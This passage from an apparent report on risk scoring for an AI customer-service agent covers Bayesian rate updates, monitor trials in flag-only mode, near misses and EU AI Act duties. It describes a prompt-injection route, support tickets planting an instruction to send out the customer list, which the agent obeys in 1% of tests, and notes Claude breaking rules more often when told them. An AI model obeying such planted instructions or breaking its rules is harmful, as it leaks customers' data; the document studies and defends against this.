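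If the agent stays the same, three monthly updates give the same final estimate as one quarterly update, because the counts and runs add up. The retailer could therefore update its records monthly but move money between checks only once a quarter, when the estimates rest on more evidence.

### When old evidence stops counting

Different changes make different parts of the evidence unreliable:

| Change | What the retailer should doubt | What probably still holds |
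|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Violation rates for every rule | Average loss per violation |
| New tool | Rates for rules that the tool could help break | Rates for unrelated rules |
| New users | Violation rates, and losses if the new customers have more at stake | Results of exact checks, such as the refund limit |
| New monitor | The old catch rate and false alarm rate | Rates from random audits, unless blocking changes how the agent behaves |

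Even a change meant to improve safety can reduce it. In the study of security plans described earlier, Claude broke the company's rules more often when its instructions included them.

An organisation can only discount old evidence if it knows something changed. KYA calculates a fingerprint from 18 of an agent's settings, including its instructions, model and tools, and alerts staff if the fingerprint changes. Quadri acknowledges that this doesn't detect when a provider updates a model without renaming it, a tool returns different data, or the documents an agent searches change. The retailer could look for these changes by running the same test cases every week. KYA also compares the human oversight an agent is supposed to have with what happens in practice. If staff are meant to share decisions with an agent but it acts alone in 90% of runs, evidence from closely supervised runs may not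 apply to it.

Evidence can also become less useful over time without any single obvious change. KYA halves the credit an agent gets for a safety audit after 180 days. The retailer could discount old audits more gradually, since an audit is about as useful on day 181 as on day 180.

### Restarting after a change

A full reset discards useful evidence, while no reset treats the new agent as if it were the old one. A partial reset multiplies both gamma settings by the fraction of the old evidence that the organisation wants to keep. Suppose the retailer adopts a new model and keeps a quarter of its identity evidence. The shape falls from 17 to 4.25 and the rate parameter from 0.4 to 0.1. The estimate is still 42.5, but the 90% range widens from 27–61 to about 15–81, and new results will move it faster. If an audit of 1,000 runs with the new model finds two violations, the estimate becomes

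(4.25 + 2) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 31 per 10,000 runs.

Without the reset, it would have been 38. The fraction to keep is a judgement, and a small one is safer after a new model than after a minor edit to the instructions. The retailer could organise the whole change as follows:

1. Record what changed and when, and give the new agent its own version number.
2. List the rules that the change could affect, and choose how much old evidence to keep for each before seeing any new results.
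3. Run the fixed test cases on the new version, including planted violations.
4. Send the new version a tenth of the work for a month and have staff read all 1,000 runs, which uses the usual audit budget.
5. Run any new check in flag-only mode, and leave the existing blocks switched on.
6. Update the scores and thresholds, have somebody approve them, and then extend the new version to all customers.

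In flag-only mode, a check records what it would have blocked but lets the action go ahead. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "passive listening". The monitor receives a copy of each message, so it adds no delay. The paper also describes a hybrid in which one layer blocks critical threats and another only flags less serious ones. The hybrid is safer for a trial because a new tone check can run in flag-only mode while the customer data check still stops leaks.

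A trial of this size measures the false alarm rate more precisely than the catch rate. If a new identity check flags 20 of about 1,000 harmless runs, its false alarm rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. But at the revised rate, the trial would contain only about four identity violations, too few to measure the catch rate, so the retailer also needs to test the check on planted violations. Since flag-only mode cannot show how the agent will react to a block, the retailer should also watch the first blocked runs closely.

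The record of each score, including superseded ones, should give the rate and its range, the evidence behind it, any discount, the agent version and the person who approved the score. When somebody restores an earlier version of an agent in KYA, the software saves it as a new version and leaves the history intact.

### Harms too rare to count

Updating scores from incidents alone works poorly when the organisation expects no incidents. In the earlier illustration, one customer data leak in a hundred costs $1.9 million and the rest cost $1,000 each. If there were two leaks a month without monitoring, a large one would happen about once every 50 months but account for 95% of the expected loss.

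If that estimate is right, the retailer has a 79% chance of getting through a year without a large leak. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still 62%. A clean year is thus only slightly more likely under the lower rate, and does little to show which rate is correct. In the gamma-Poisson model, finding no violations multiplies the estimate by

a ÷ (a + number of violations expected).

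With a shape of 2 and 0.24 large leaks expected in a year, a clean year lowers the estimate by 11%. If the identity audit had found no violations when the retailer expected six, the same formula would have lowered that estimate by 75%. A very weak prior would make the estimate fall sharply after a clean year, so rare harms need carefully chosen priors. KYA goes further and adds risk points when an agent has no audit evidence, because an untested agent may be dangerous.

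**Near misses** can provide counts where harm cannot. The random audit found no customer data violations, but the customer data check read outgoing emails in all 30,000 runs. Suppose it stopped five leaks. Because it catches 80% of violations, those runs are worth 24,000 fully checked ones. Starting from a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 1, the revised rate is

(2 + 5) ÷ (1 + 2.4) = 2.1 per 10,000 runs.

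The estimate hardly changes, but it is now based on much more evidence. It also depends on the catch rate, and would be 2.8 if the check caught only half of violations. Staff have to determine whether each blocked email was a real leak, because most of the check's alarms are false.

**Precursor events** are steps toward a harm. For the largest leaks, one precursor is a support ticket with a planted instruction to send out the whole customer list. Suppose a search of a year's tickets finds 24 such tickets in 120,000 runs, or 2 per 10,000. The retailer then needs to know how often the agent would obey the instruction.

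**Targeted tests** can measure that. The retailer plants 500 such tickets in a copy of its system, and the agent tries to send the list in five cases, or 1%. The estimated rate is

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per 10,000 runs,

or about once in 50 months, before any monitoring. The test result alone leaves a range of roughly 0.3% to 2.3% for how often the agent obeys, so the rate could easily be a third of this estimate or double it. But the estimate comes from 24 tickets and five failures, where the incident log offers only a clean year.

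The calculation covers one route to a large leak, and the retailer would need to add others, such as an employee asking for the list under a pretext. It also assumes that real attackers write tickets like the test ones. A precursor is useful only if it can lead to the harm, so a fall in rude replies is no reason to lower the score for leaks. Quadri says a rise in unsupported answers often comes hours or days before someone discovers a change in an agent, but he gives no measurements. It is therefore better to treat such a rise as a reason to investigate than as evidence for a new rate.

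### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will be legally required to update their risk assessments. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires risk management for high-risk AI systems to be "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating. The provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, evaluate others that emerge from monitoring after release, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Tests must use metrics and probability thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. The article does not require numerical risk scores or set an interval for reviews.

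Article 72 of the Act covers the evidence for those updates. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. An incident log that depends on customer complaints would be a weak basis for meeting this duty. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. They must follow a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

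In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirements in Article 9. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The retailer's customer-service agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that assesses loan applicants would fall under Annex III. Papers written before the change give the old date.

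The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, so Article 72 appears to have kept its original date of August 2026. It has limited practical effect for now, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

Changing an agent can also bring it under the Act. Most high-risk systems in use before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider that relies on this exception will need version records to show what it changed and when.
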